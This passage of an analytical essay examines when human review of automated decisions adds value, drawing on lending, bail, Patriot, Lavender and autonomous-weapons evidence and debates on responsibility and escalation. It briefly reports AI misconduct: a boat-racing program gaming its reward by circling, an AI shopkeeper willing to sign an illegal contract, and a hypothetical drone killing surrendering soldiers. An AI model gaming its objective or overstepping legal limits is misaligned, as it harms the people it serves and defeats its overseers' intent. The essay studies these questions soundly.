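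Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a mistake if they were following a recommendation. If so, judges will tend to miss the algorithm's errors whenever agreeing with it is safer for them.

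### Where lenders improved on the model

Lending provides better evidence for keeping people involved. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit and nearly 500,000 of their customers. The firms subscribed to a platform whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for moving the limit up or down, and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures.

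Firms with the slider departed from the model more, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. Credit risk fell among private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence, but the slider made no detectable difference to risk for other customers. When several lenders competed for the same customer, firms with the slider took on worse risks but gained more sales, which may have been what they wanted.

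Because the researchers assigned the slider at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the hiring study. But it compares more discretion with less, not people with a machine working alone. One of the researchers also sat on the platform's advisory board. The result for obscure companies is still plausible, because a supplier who has dealt with a small workshop for years may know things about it that aren't in any database, and that knowledge raises *c*.

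People should not necessarily take all the difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. The algorithm has the advantage when a loan is complex because it involves many numbers, but a person does when the important facts are not in the data.

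*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that let an AI model decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business had trouble growing. The company brought back loan officers, who now read the model's report, talk to each applicant online for about half an hour, and make the final decision. It restored this human check in order to grow, whereas Premise 3 predicts that competitors who drop their checks will pull ahead.

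The officers' effect on profit was mixed. For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. On average the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but the median effect was almost zero, and they improved on the model in 52% of cases. The comparison covers only loans that the officers approved, so it leaves out any losses they avoided by refusing bad loans.

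The value officers added varied widely around the average, and Chen and colleagues could explain some of the variation. Officers added more when their notes recorded details such as a family's willingness to help the borrower or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, in the half-hour before dinner, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation than either private information or conflicts of interest.

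### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

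When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resembled a human check on an automated decision.

One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly because the AI was right 73% of the time at both tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People working alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, little better than guessing, and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds. In 1,000 cases, human involvement would therefore add 40 errors to the AI's 270 on the reviews and remove 170 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when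 to trust the AI.

These experiments are old by AI standards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that they mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories, and that the results may not apply to current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

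The update therefore gives no sign that the problem has gone away, but it has weaknesses too. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models must be well behind those now in use. The 171 comparisons may also differ from the rest. In many of the experiments, people used AI to help with a task rather than reviewing a decision a machine had already made.

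Two features of both analyses may make human involvement look somewhat worse than it is. They use the better of person and machine as the standard of comparison, picked after the results are known, whereas an employer has to choose beforehand. More importantly, a study of average accuracy usually counts every mistake equally, which amounts to setting *L* equal to *M*. The reviewer who turned 50 errors into 58 would fail such a test, even though she saved her employer over £26,000 before wages. Hospitals and armies care most about rare, terrible errors, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch those.

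Both analyses also offer some support for dividing the work rather than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

### Automation bias and the Patriot accidents

Reviewers may miss errors they could have caught, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This tendency is called automation bias. The best-known military examples are two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

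In the first accident, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and included little about false alarms.

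John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army since its early years, studied the human side of the accidents. In his account, the Army had automated the system without working out what the remaining work would demand of its operators. They might watch a screen for hours while nothing happened, then have a minute or less to notice that the machine was wrong. People are poor at this kind of monitoring. The Army had also trained its crews in routine drills, but they needed enough expertise to doubt the system. A crew could therefore have the authority to hold fire but no good basis for deciding whether to.

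A calculation with invented numbers shows why a crew might trust such a system too much. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery that mistakes one in 2,000 of them for a missile, and the enemy fires ten missiles, all of which the battery detects. It raises 15 alarms, and 5 of them are false. The crew's decision depends on the chance that an alarm is false, which is one third here and is the *p* in the formula. But an instructor could truthfully tell them that the system is right about 99.95% of friendly aircraft, and they might take that to mean that its alarms are almost always right.

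The accidents are a reason not to assume that a trained person at the console will catch the machine's errors. To raise *c*, an army would have to teach crews how the system fails and let them practise on false alarms. The accidents don't show that crews should always wait, though. If an alarm is real, a crew that delays may lose the battery, so *t* can be enormous.

### Target review in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call about a database called Lavender, which at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom AI had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said the military approved its wide use for recommending targets after a sample proved 90% accurate. One officer, who spent about 20 seconds on each target, said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

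The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said the database cross-references intelligence sources and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, since the officers are anonymous and the records are secret. But the two accounts of review could both be true, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it.

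If the officers are right about the numbers, about 3,700 men, a tenth of the list, did not belong on it. The loss from an uncaught error is the death of somebody who was not a fighter, and often of his family too, because, according to the officers, the military preferred to strike low-ranking men at home. With *p* and *L* that high, a careful check would be worth a great deal. It would also have been feasible, since 20 reviewers spending ten minutes on each name could have examined all 37,000 in about eight working weeks.

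Automation bias can explain only part of this. The officer quoted above did not think the machine was infallible, and knew he was adding nothing. Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and time, so one had to accept the machine's margin of error. The officers also described pressure to produce more targets. On this account, commanders had decided how much effort to put into avoiding a wrongful killing, and a more alert reviewer with the same 20 seconds would have changed little.

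The formula also leaves out the value of a reviewer's refusals as training data. Israel uses another system, the Gospel, to recommend buildings and other targets. A report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. If the military had kept those rejections, each one could have helped to reduce later errors as well as preventing one strike.

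### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. In a 2022 paper, he concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He thinks many such policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have had to abandon a bad algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Before adopting an algorithm, Green would have agencies justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

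Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that having a "human-in-the-loop" gives armed forces "a false sense of security", and that requiring human control can cause accidents. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot monitors the launch but keeps their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. In terms of the formula, the Navy removed this check because it found that *f* was too high.

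Green's argument is convincing for the rules he describes. It also explains why a check that catches nothing may be worse than no check, since it can raise *p* by keeping a bad machine in use. But it does not show that oversight must fail, and the field studies suggest what makes it work.

Reviewers need information that the machine lacks, which the best judges and the suppliers of obscure companies seem to have had. They also need time and a manageable workload, or they will fall behind. They need real authority to refuse, which is roughly what the slider gave Costello's lenders, and a reason to use it well. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. Chen and colleagues found that the officers then made better use of private information and that most conflicts of interest did less damage.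 But better incentives did not make up for a lack of time. Complexity and fatigue did more damage than before, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about.

Instructions can help too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who disagreed more did worse. This may be because the loan officers were examining the recommendations while the managers were following their own preferences, though neither study tests that directly.

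An employer can also choose which cases to review. Suppose the machine that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions gives each decision a confidence score, and the 100 decisions with the lowest scores contain 7 of the errors. The same reviewer, looking only at those 100, would fix about 4 errors and spoil about 4 correct decisions. She would prevent around £4,200 of losses and cause less than £400, so the net gain would be nearly twice that of reviewing everything, with a tenth of the work. This depends on errors tending to get low scores. It would not have caught an error like the Patriot's if the system had classified the Tornado with high confidence.

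The evidence Green demands is also easier to gather than it may sound. An employer can slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Airports already do something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A reviewer who approves all the planted errors is providing only a nominal check.

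Premise 2 is true of a nominal check, because whoever drops it saves *t* and loses nothing. It is often true of a real check as well, when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer and all mistakes cause about the same harm. It is false when reviewers have useful information that the machine lacks, or when they catch enough of the most damaging errors. Whether someone should answer for a decision, and whether the law should require it, are separate questions. The evidence on results does not support the claim that people are useless as reviewers. But many organisations have never measured how well their reviewers perform, and one that drops a nominal check and sees no harm may wrongly conclude that it can drop its other checks too. A court that looked only at the average bail judge would make the same mistake and lose the one in ten judges who improved on the algorithm.

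## Which decisions need a person even if the machine performs better?

If a machine makes fewer errors than any person, and having people check its decisions would make the results worse, anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a reason other than accuracy. Some writers argue that people have to settle what counts as an error. Others argue that somebody must answer for the harm, or that people have a right to decisions they can understand and contest. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues instead that we have a duty to use machines if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

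### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which roughly match the four steps of Boyd's decision cycle. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle on a screen is a missile launcher or a civilian truck. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters.

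For example, suppose software is 90% sure that a vehicle is a launcher rather than a civilian truck. Let *E* be the harm if a launcher escapes and *T* the harm of destroying a civilian truck. Attacking is better only if 0.9 × *E* is greater than 0.1 × *T*, so *T* must be less than nine times *E*. The software estimates the probability, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is to kill a truck driver than to let a launcher escape.

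Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. If an army's software identifies a thousand vehicles a day, the army has to decide what to do about each one. But better prediction can make judgment matter less in a particular case. If an identification is 99.99% certain, attacking is better unless *T* is at least 9,999 times *E*, so officers who disagree about the ratio may still agree on what to do.

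People can also make a judgment once and have a machine apply it many times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this leads to automation, and expect it to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. It works only if somebody can specify in advance which action suits which situation. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, but doctors treat diabetes or depression differently in different patients. Automation therefore depends on having both good data and clear aims:

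| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in choosing targets) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People work with machines (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to fully automate many logistical and administrative tasks. They think war more often combines poor data with difficult judgment, partly because the enemy has a reason to make the data worse and the judgment harder. If a machine becomes good at solving a problem, the enemy will try to change the problem, perhaps by inventing new tactics, feeding the machine false data or putting launchers beside hospitals. A machine that outperformed people last year might do worse than them this year. New tactics fool people too, so this is a better reason to monitor the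 machine than to assume that people would beat it.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) traces the difference between automating commerce and automating war to their institutions. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because it has standard maps, records of many earlier trips and settled goals. War tends to destroy such conditions. Lindsay revives an objection from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on software for the Reagan administration's planned missile defence. Parnas pointed out that the software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles, that the enemy could change those missiles on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Armed forces usually repair faulty software in the field, but this battle would last only 30 to 90 minutes.

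Parnas's point about testing still applies, though he was writing about older software. So does Wiener's similar point about nuclear war, although people are untested in such wars too. Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed will always be ten years away is too dismissive now that software can carry out cyber-attacks.

### Why firms can't write down everything they want

Objectives are hard to specify in business too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract with a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that people usually can't write one, because they can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out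 what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

An AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, has similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by going round in circles without finishing the race.

Human workers fill many gaps in their contracts by drawing on law and custom. Suppose a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries would knock the vase over. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's trial showed a similar gap when it was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions.

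Greater competence doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions when the objective is flawed. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to sell customers repairs they don't need. A machine with the same incentive could be much better at selling them, and the garage's accounts would look excellent. If we call the machine "better" because it scores well on the written objective, we may be measuring how well it exploits the difference between that objective and what we want.

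This comparison doesn't prove that a person must make every decision the contract leaves open. In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use, authority over an asset should go to the party whose choices outside the contract most affect the joint profit. That could be the machine, if its designers managed to give it goals that cover everything the owner cares about. But people also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because they expect to learn more and renegotiate, and an owner who has handed over the choice of aims can no longer renegotiate. The comparison is therefore a good reason for people to keep supervising a firm and choosing its aims, even if machines make nearly all its individual decisions.

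### Could machines learn judgment as well?

One objection is that machines can learn what people value from examples. If software can predict how a commander would weigh a truck driver's life, judgment becomes another kind of prediction, and its price falls too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss methods that infer a reward function from human feedback, but they think embedding a community's values in a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action varies too much. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgently needed medical equipment, breaking a vase in its path may be fine, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build machines that can consult human norms as a worker does.

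This objection is much stronger now than it was in 2018, because companies have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing and feedback. A current model would very probably tell the robot to go round the vase, and could also discuss what to do if the vase were sacred. Where people mostly agree and their views are settled, a machine may well learn to apply those views more consistently than a tired officer would.

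It is less clear what a machine should learn when people disagree. Suppose three ministers are considering war, sanctions and talks. The first prefers war to sanctions and sanctions to talks. The second prefers sanctions to talks and talks to war. The third prefers talks to war and war to sanctions. Two of the three prefer war to sanctions, two prefer sanctions to talks, and two prefer talks to war, so each option loses to another by a majority. Even a machine with a perfect record of their preferences could not determine from it what the cabinet wanted. Somebody could give it a rule for selecting one of the three options, but choosing that rule is itself a judgment about whose wishes should prevail.

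The ministers may also not have made up their minds. If they form their views by arguing with one another, they have no settled preference for the machine to discover beforehand. Even correctly predicting that someone would agree is different from having their agreement. A bank may know that a customer would accept a loan, but it can't sign for her. So if a machine has learned people's values, that could justify automating many routine judgments, but it doesn't by itself give the machine the authority to decide whether a country goes to war.

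### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person did this, we would charge them with a war crime.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for such deaths. We owe our enemies at least that much respect, and we could not prosecute war crimes otherwise. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and it may have learned its behaviour after leaving them. The commander accepted some risk by using the weapon, as he would by firing artillery,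 but Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold him responsible for a choice of target that the machine really made itself. The machine can't be responsible because we can't punish it meaningfully. Punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be capable of it. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

The weakest step concerns the commander. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them, so either the machine is a moral agent we can blame or the responsibility lies with people. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers answers this fairly well, because children make real decisions in war and we still don't hold them fully responsible. But we do blame the adults who sent them, and we could similarly blame a commander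 for releasing a machine whose choices he couldn't foresee.

The law already has ways to assign responsibility for what a machine does. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the technology ethics think tank IEET, points out that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. Some philosophers suggest that a senior official could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. That would give the victims' families somebody to hold to account, but it would do little to prevent deaths if the official didn't understand the machine.

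### Meaningful human control

A more demanding answer is to require a kind of control that makes it fair to hold a person responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and belongs to that person. They extend this theory to people acting through machines and arrive at two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

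Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can test this by asking what the system would do in different circumstances, such as whether a weapon would detect children at the target and hold fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A machine can therefore have an excellent record and still fail this condition, and it may perform much worse when its surroundings change.

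Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts this responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

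Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. A highly autonomous weapon could satisfy both conditions if a well-trained commander used it only where it behaved as he intended, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current training and institutions are good enough for this. They also admit that control doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it.

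This account solves much of Sparrow's problem for single decisions, because the responsible person can do most of their work beforehand. It fits full automation badly, because if nobody supervised a system or chose its aims, its original designers might satisfy the tracing condition at first, but their understanding would become less relevant as the system and the war changed.

### The moral crumple zone

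An organisation may be tempted to keep a person near the machine mainly to have someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this arrangement after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Elish noted that the driver might face a charge of vehicular manslaughter, although other people had designed the system she was monitoring.

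Her longer example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps and made things much worse. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that became clogged that night. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make mistakes, but other people had decided what information they would have.

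Sparrow worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be held responsible. A rule that only requires a human in the loop could appear to address Sparrow's worry and still produce the unfairness Elish describes. To avoid this, investigators would have to ask what the operator, designers and managers could each have known and done.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes what it is like to be responsible for a decision to fire. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his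 commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

He had real authority and made the decision himself, so he was not a moral crumple zone. His commander could question him, and the wounded men could know who had given the order and why. Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean.

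His story also shows a well-trained person with good support making a terrible mistake. "I still got it wrong," he writes. All his sources pointed in the same direction, so a machine with the same information might have made the same error. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. His account is good evidence that a person can answer for a decision in a way no current weapon can, but it is no evidence that humans shoot the wrong people less often than machines would.

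### Decisions that people can contest

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, makes a different argument, about the legitimacy of "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. He modelled it on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, which is that knowing the right answer doesn't give somebody the right to impose it on everyone else. Public decisions bind people who disagree with them, so a legitimate procedure must allow those people to understand the decisions and take part in making or challenging them. If officials rely on algorithms that nobody affected can follow, the procedure loses some of its legitimacy even if its results improve. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about decisions that no human answers for.

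Danaher considers resisting such systems and accommodating ourselves to them, but he thinks neither is likely to succeed without risking other things we value. He therefore warns about what people may lose and offers little assurance that they can keep it.

People easily overestimate how understandable human decisions are. A judge may give a respectable reason for detaining somebody when the real cause is a frightening case she heard about last week. If a machine could explain its decisions accurately, they might be easier to challenge than the judge's. But an explanation is of limited use to somebody who has no way to get the decision or the rule behind it changed.

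This right can take much less staff time than having a person approve everything. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and a person needs an hour to review one. Reviewing them all would take 100,000 hours, but if 2% of claimants appeal, reviewing only the appeals would take 2,000 hours, little more than one employee's working year. The agency could automate the first decision and still give everyone who objected a hearing before a person who could overrule the machine. Appeals work badly for irreversible decisions, and they cannot help someone a missile has already killed. They also matter less for a share trade between two willing firms than for a prison sentence.

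### A duty to automate?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin argued that robots might behave better in war than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be perfect. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, angry or seeking revenge. A robot has no such emotions, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait until it is surer of its target. It could also combine information from several sensors faster than a person can, and report crimes that soldiers might conceal. Arkin proposed building in a component that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. If such robots did behave better than soldiers, sending soldiers instead would lead to more innocent deaths.

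Opponents of this argument should take it seriously, because the dead civilians matter at least as much as our wish to have someone to blame. Objecting that machines aren't good enough yet doesn't refute it, since Arkin's claim applies only if they are better. But "better" has to mean fewer wrongful deaths in total, which a lower error rate doesn't guarantee. If a robot kills 10% fewer people wrongfully per attack, but its army launches 20% more attacks because attacks are now cheaper and safer for its own side, wrongful deaths rise by 8%.

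To see what each argument commits people to, suppose a supervised system would cause 100 wrongful deaths in a war and a fully automated one would cause 90. In the supervised system, people approve the attacks, oversee the results and choose the aims, while in the automated one they do none of these things.

It would be hard to know whether the difference was real. Even if every death were independent, chance alone would give the difference between the two totals a standard deviation of about 14, so a gap of 10 would mean very little. To detect a 10% improvement with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard deviations), we would need about 760 wrongful deaths under the supervised system and 684 under the other. To detect a 50% improvement, we would need only 24 deaths and 12. Real deaths come in clusters, since one bad strike can kill a whole family, so we would need more deaths than these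 figures suggest.

If we nevertheless assume that the figures are right, much of the argument from judgment no longer applies, because we have already agreed which deaths are wrongful and assumed that the machine avoids them more often. Goldfarb and Lindsay could still doubt that the advantage would last once the enemy adapted, but they would have less reason to if it grew to 50% and persisted for years.

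Sparrow treats responsibility as a condition of any just war, so he would have to reject the automated system whether it saved 10 people or 99, if nobody could fairly answer for the remaining deaths. At 99 this is very hard to accept, because most of those people would surely rather live than have somebody answer for their deaths. A more moderate defender might accept up to five extra deaths in every 100 to keep somebody responsible. She would then keep the supervised system if automation reduced deaths by 1%, but not if it reduced them by 10%. Choosing five rather than three or eight seems hard to justify.

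Legitimacy depends largely on who has consented. If citizens voted for the automated system because it saved lives, and could later vote to remove it, Danaher would have less to object to. But the civilians in most danger often live in the enemy's country and have no vote whether a person or a machine decides, so they have little reason to prefer human decisions if those kill more of them.

Anyone who accepts Arkin's reasoning and counts only deaths must also accept some awkward conclusions. They would have to automate to save one person in 100,000, and bring soldiers back if the soldiers turned out to be better by the same margin. They would also have to let a machine decide whether to go to war if that would reduce deaths. Arkin had narrower missions in mind, and he was right to, because governments decide whether to go to war too rarely for anyone to measure a machine's advantage at it.

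The choice between these two systems also leaves out a third, in which machines carry out attacks within limits that people set, while people monitor the results and decide whether to fight at all. If the improvement came from removing people from individual attacks, this system would also cause 90 deaths. Somebody would still be responsible, and people could still challenge the aims, without causing more deaths, so Arkin's argument would give us no reason to automate the remaining decisions.

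Full automation would be justified only if removing the supervisors and ministers saved even more lives. If it reduced deaths from 90 to 85, keeping people in charge would mean five more deaths. Many people might reasonably accept that to keep the ability to change the war's aims or end it, and to keep soldiers who can refuse a ruler's orders. If it reduced deaths to 50, keeping people in charge would mean 40 more, and those people would need a much better reason to accept it.

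## Could automated forces start or escalate a war nobody chose?

Automated weapons could kill fewer civilians in each war and still make wars more likely. This could happen without any malfunction. Suppose two countries keep armed drones on either side of a disputed border. Each has programmed its drones not to start a fight, and to answer an attack with slightly less force than they receive. One drone swerves to avoid a flock of birds. The other country's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and orders a shot. The first country's software correctly detects the shot and orders a reply. Each system treats the other's reaction as an attack and neither waits for a person's approval, so the two countries can be fighting before anyone in either government knows.

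### How cautious systems can escalate

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two rival countries' swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a political crisis. If a swarm's software waits to be sure of an attack, the whole swarm may be destroyed, so it has to react within a split second. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it could start a battle. Neither country can test the encounter beforehand because its rival won't give it access to the other swarm.

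In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million, a civilian example of escalation nobody chose. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the second probably didn't own the book and would have had to buy it from the first. Together, the rules raised both prices by about 27% a round, so a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

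The same arithmetic applies to the drones on the border. Suppose each side answers with 90% of the force it detects, but overestimates that force by 20%. Each answer is then 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, times as strong as the one before, and after 30 answers the fighting is ten times as intense. Each government thinks its system reduces the fighting, and has records that show the other side escalating. If people took a day to make each response, the tenfold increase would take a month, and somebody would probably call the other government in that time. If software responds every two seconds, it takes one minute. The overestimates cause the escalation in this example, and the speed leaves people no time to notice the mistake.

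Altmann and Sauer compare unintended escalation between automated forces to the flash crash of 2010, but nobody can pause two armies the way an exchange can pause trading. They accept that the danger mostly disappears if only one side has autonomous weapons. A battle between drones also need not become a war if people still control the rest of the army, because they can refuse to send it in. But they would have to decide this with their drones destroyed and their own records showing that the enemy attacked first.

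Fast weapons may also frighten leaders into war before any drone has moved. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this argument in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills", and GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces a talk he gave on it. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his remark that a country fighting at machine speed can win sooner but can also lose sooner. Suppose a leader thinks her country would lose 10 units by striking first, 40 by being struck first, and nothing if there were peace. She should strike if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. If automated weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 100, she should strike if she thinks the chance is above 10%. Her rival can make the same calculation, so each leader's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. If war followed, the leaders would have chosen it, but only because each expected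 the other to attack.

### Superiority and security

Premise 3 assumes that whoever drops human checks gains an advantage over whoever keeps them. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, though he accepts that the American armed forces have good reasons to seek it. Accidents can still happen even if superior weapons deter enemies from attacking. Other countries also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does, and they may spend less on safety. The United States could therefore face more danger each year even if it stays ahead of every rival.

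Danzig's argument weakens the case for racing, but it doesn't support relying on human checks, because he thought keeping humans in the loop brought little and declining benefit. He recommended designing systems that fail less harmfully, planning for accidents, and working with opponents to help them control their own weapons. The risk of being hit by a missile nobody meant to fire gives a country a very good reason to make its opponent's weapons safer, even though it would have no reason to do so if it wanted only to win.

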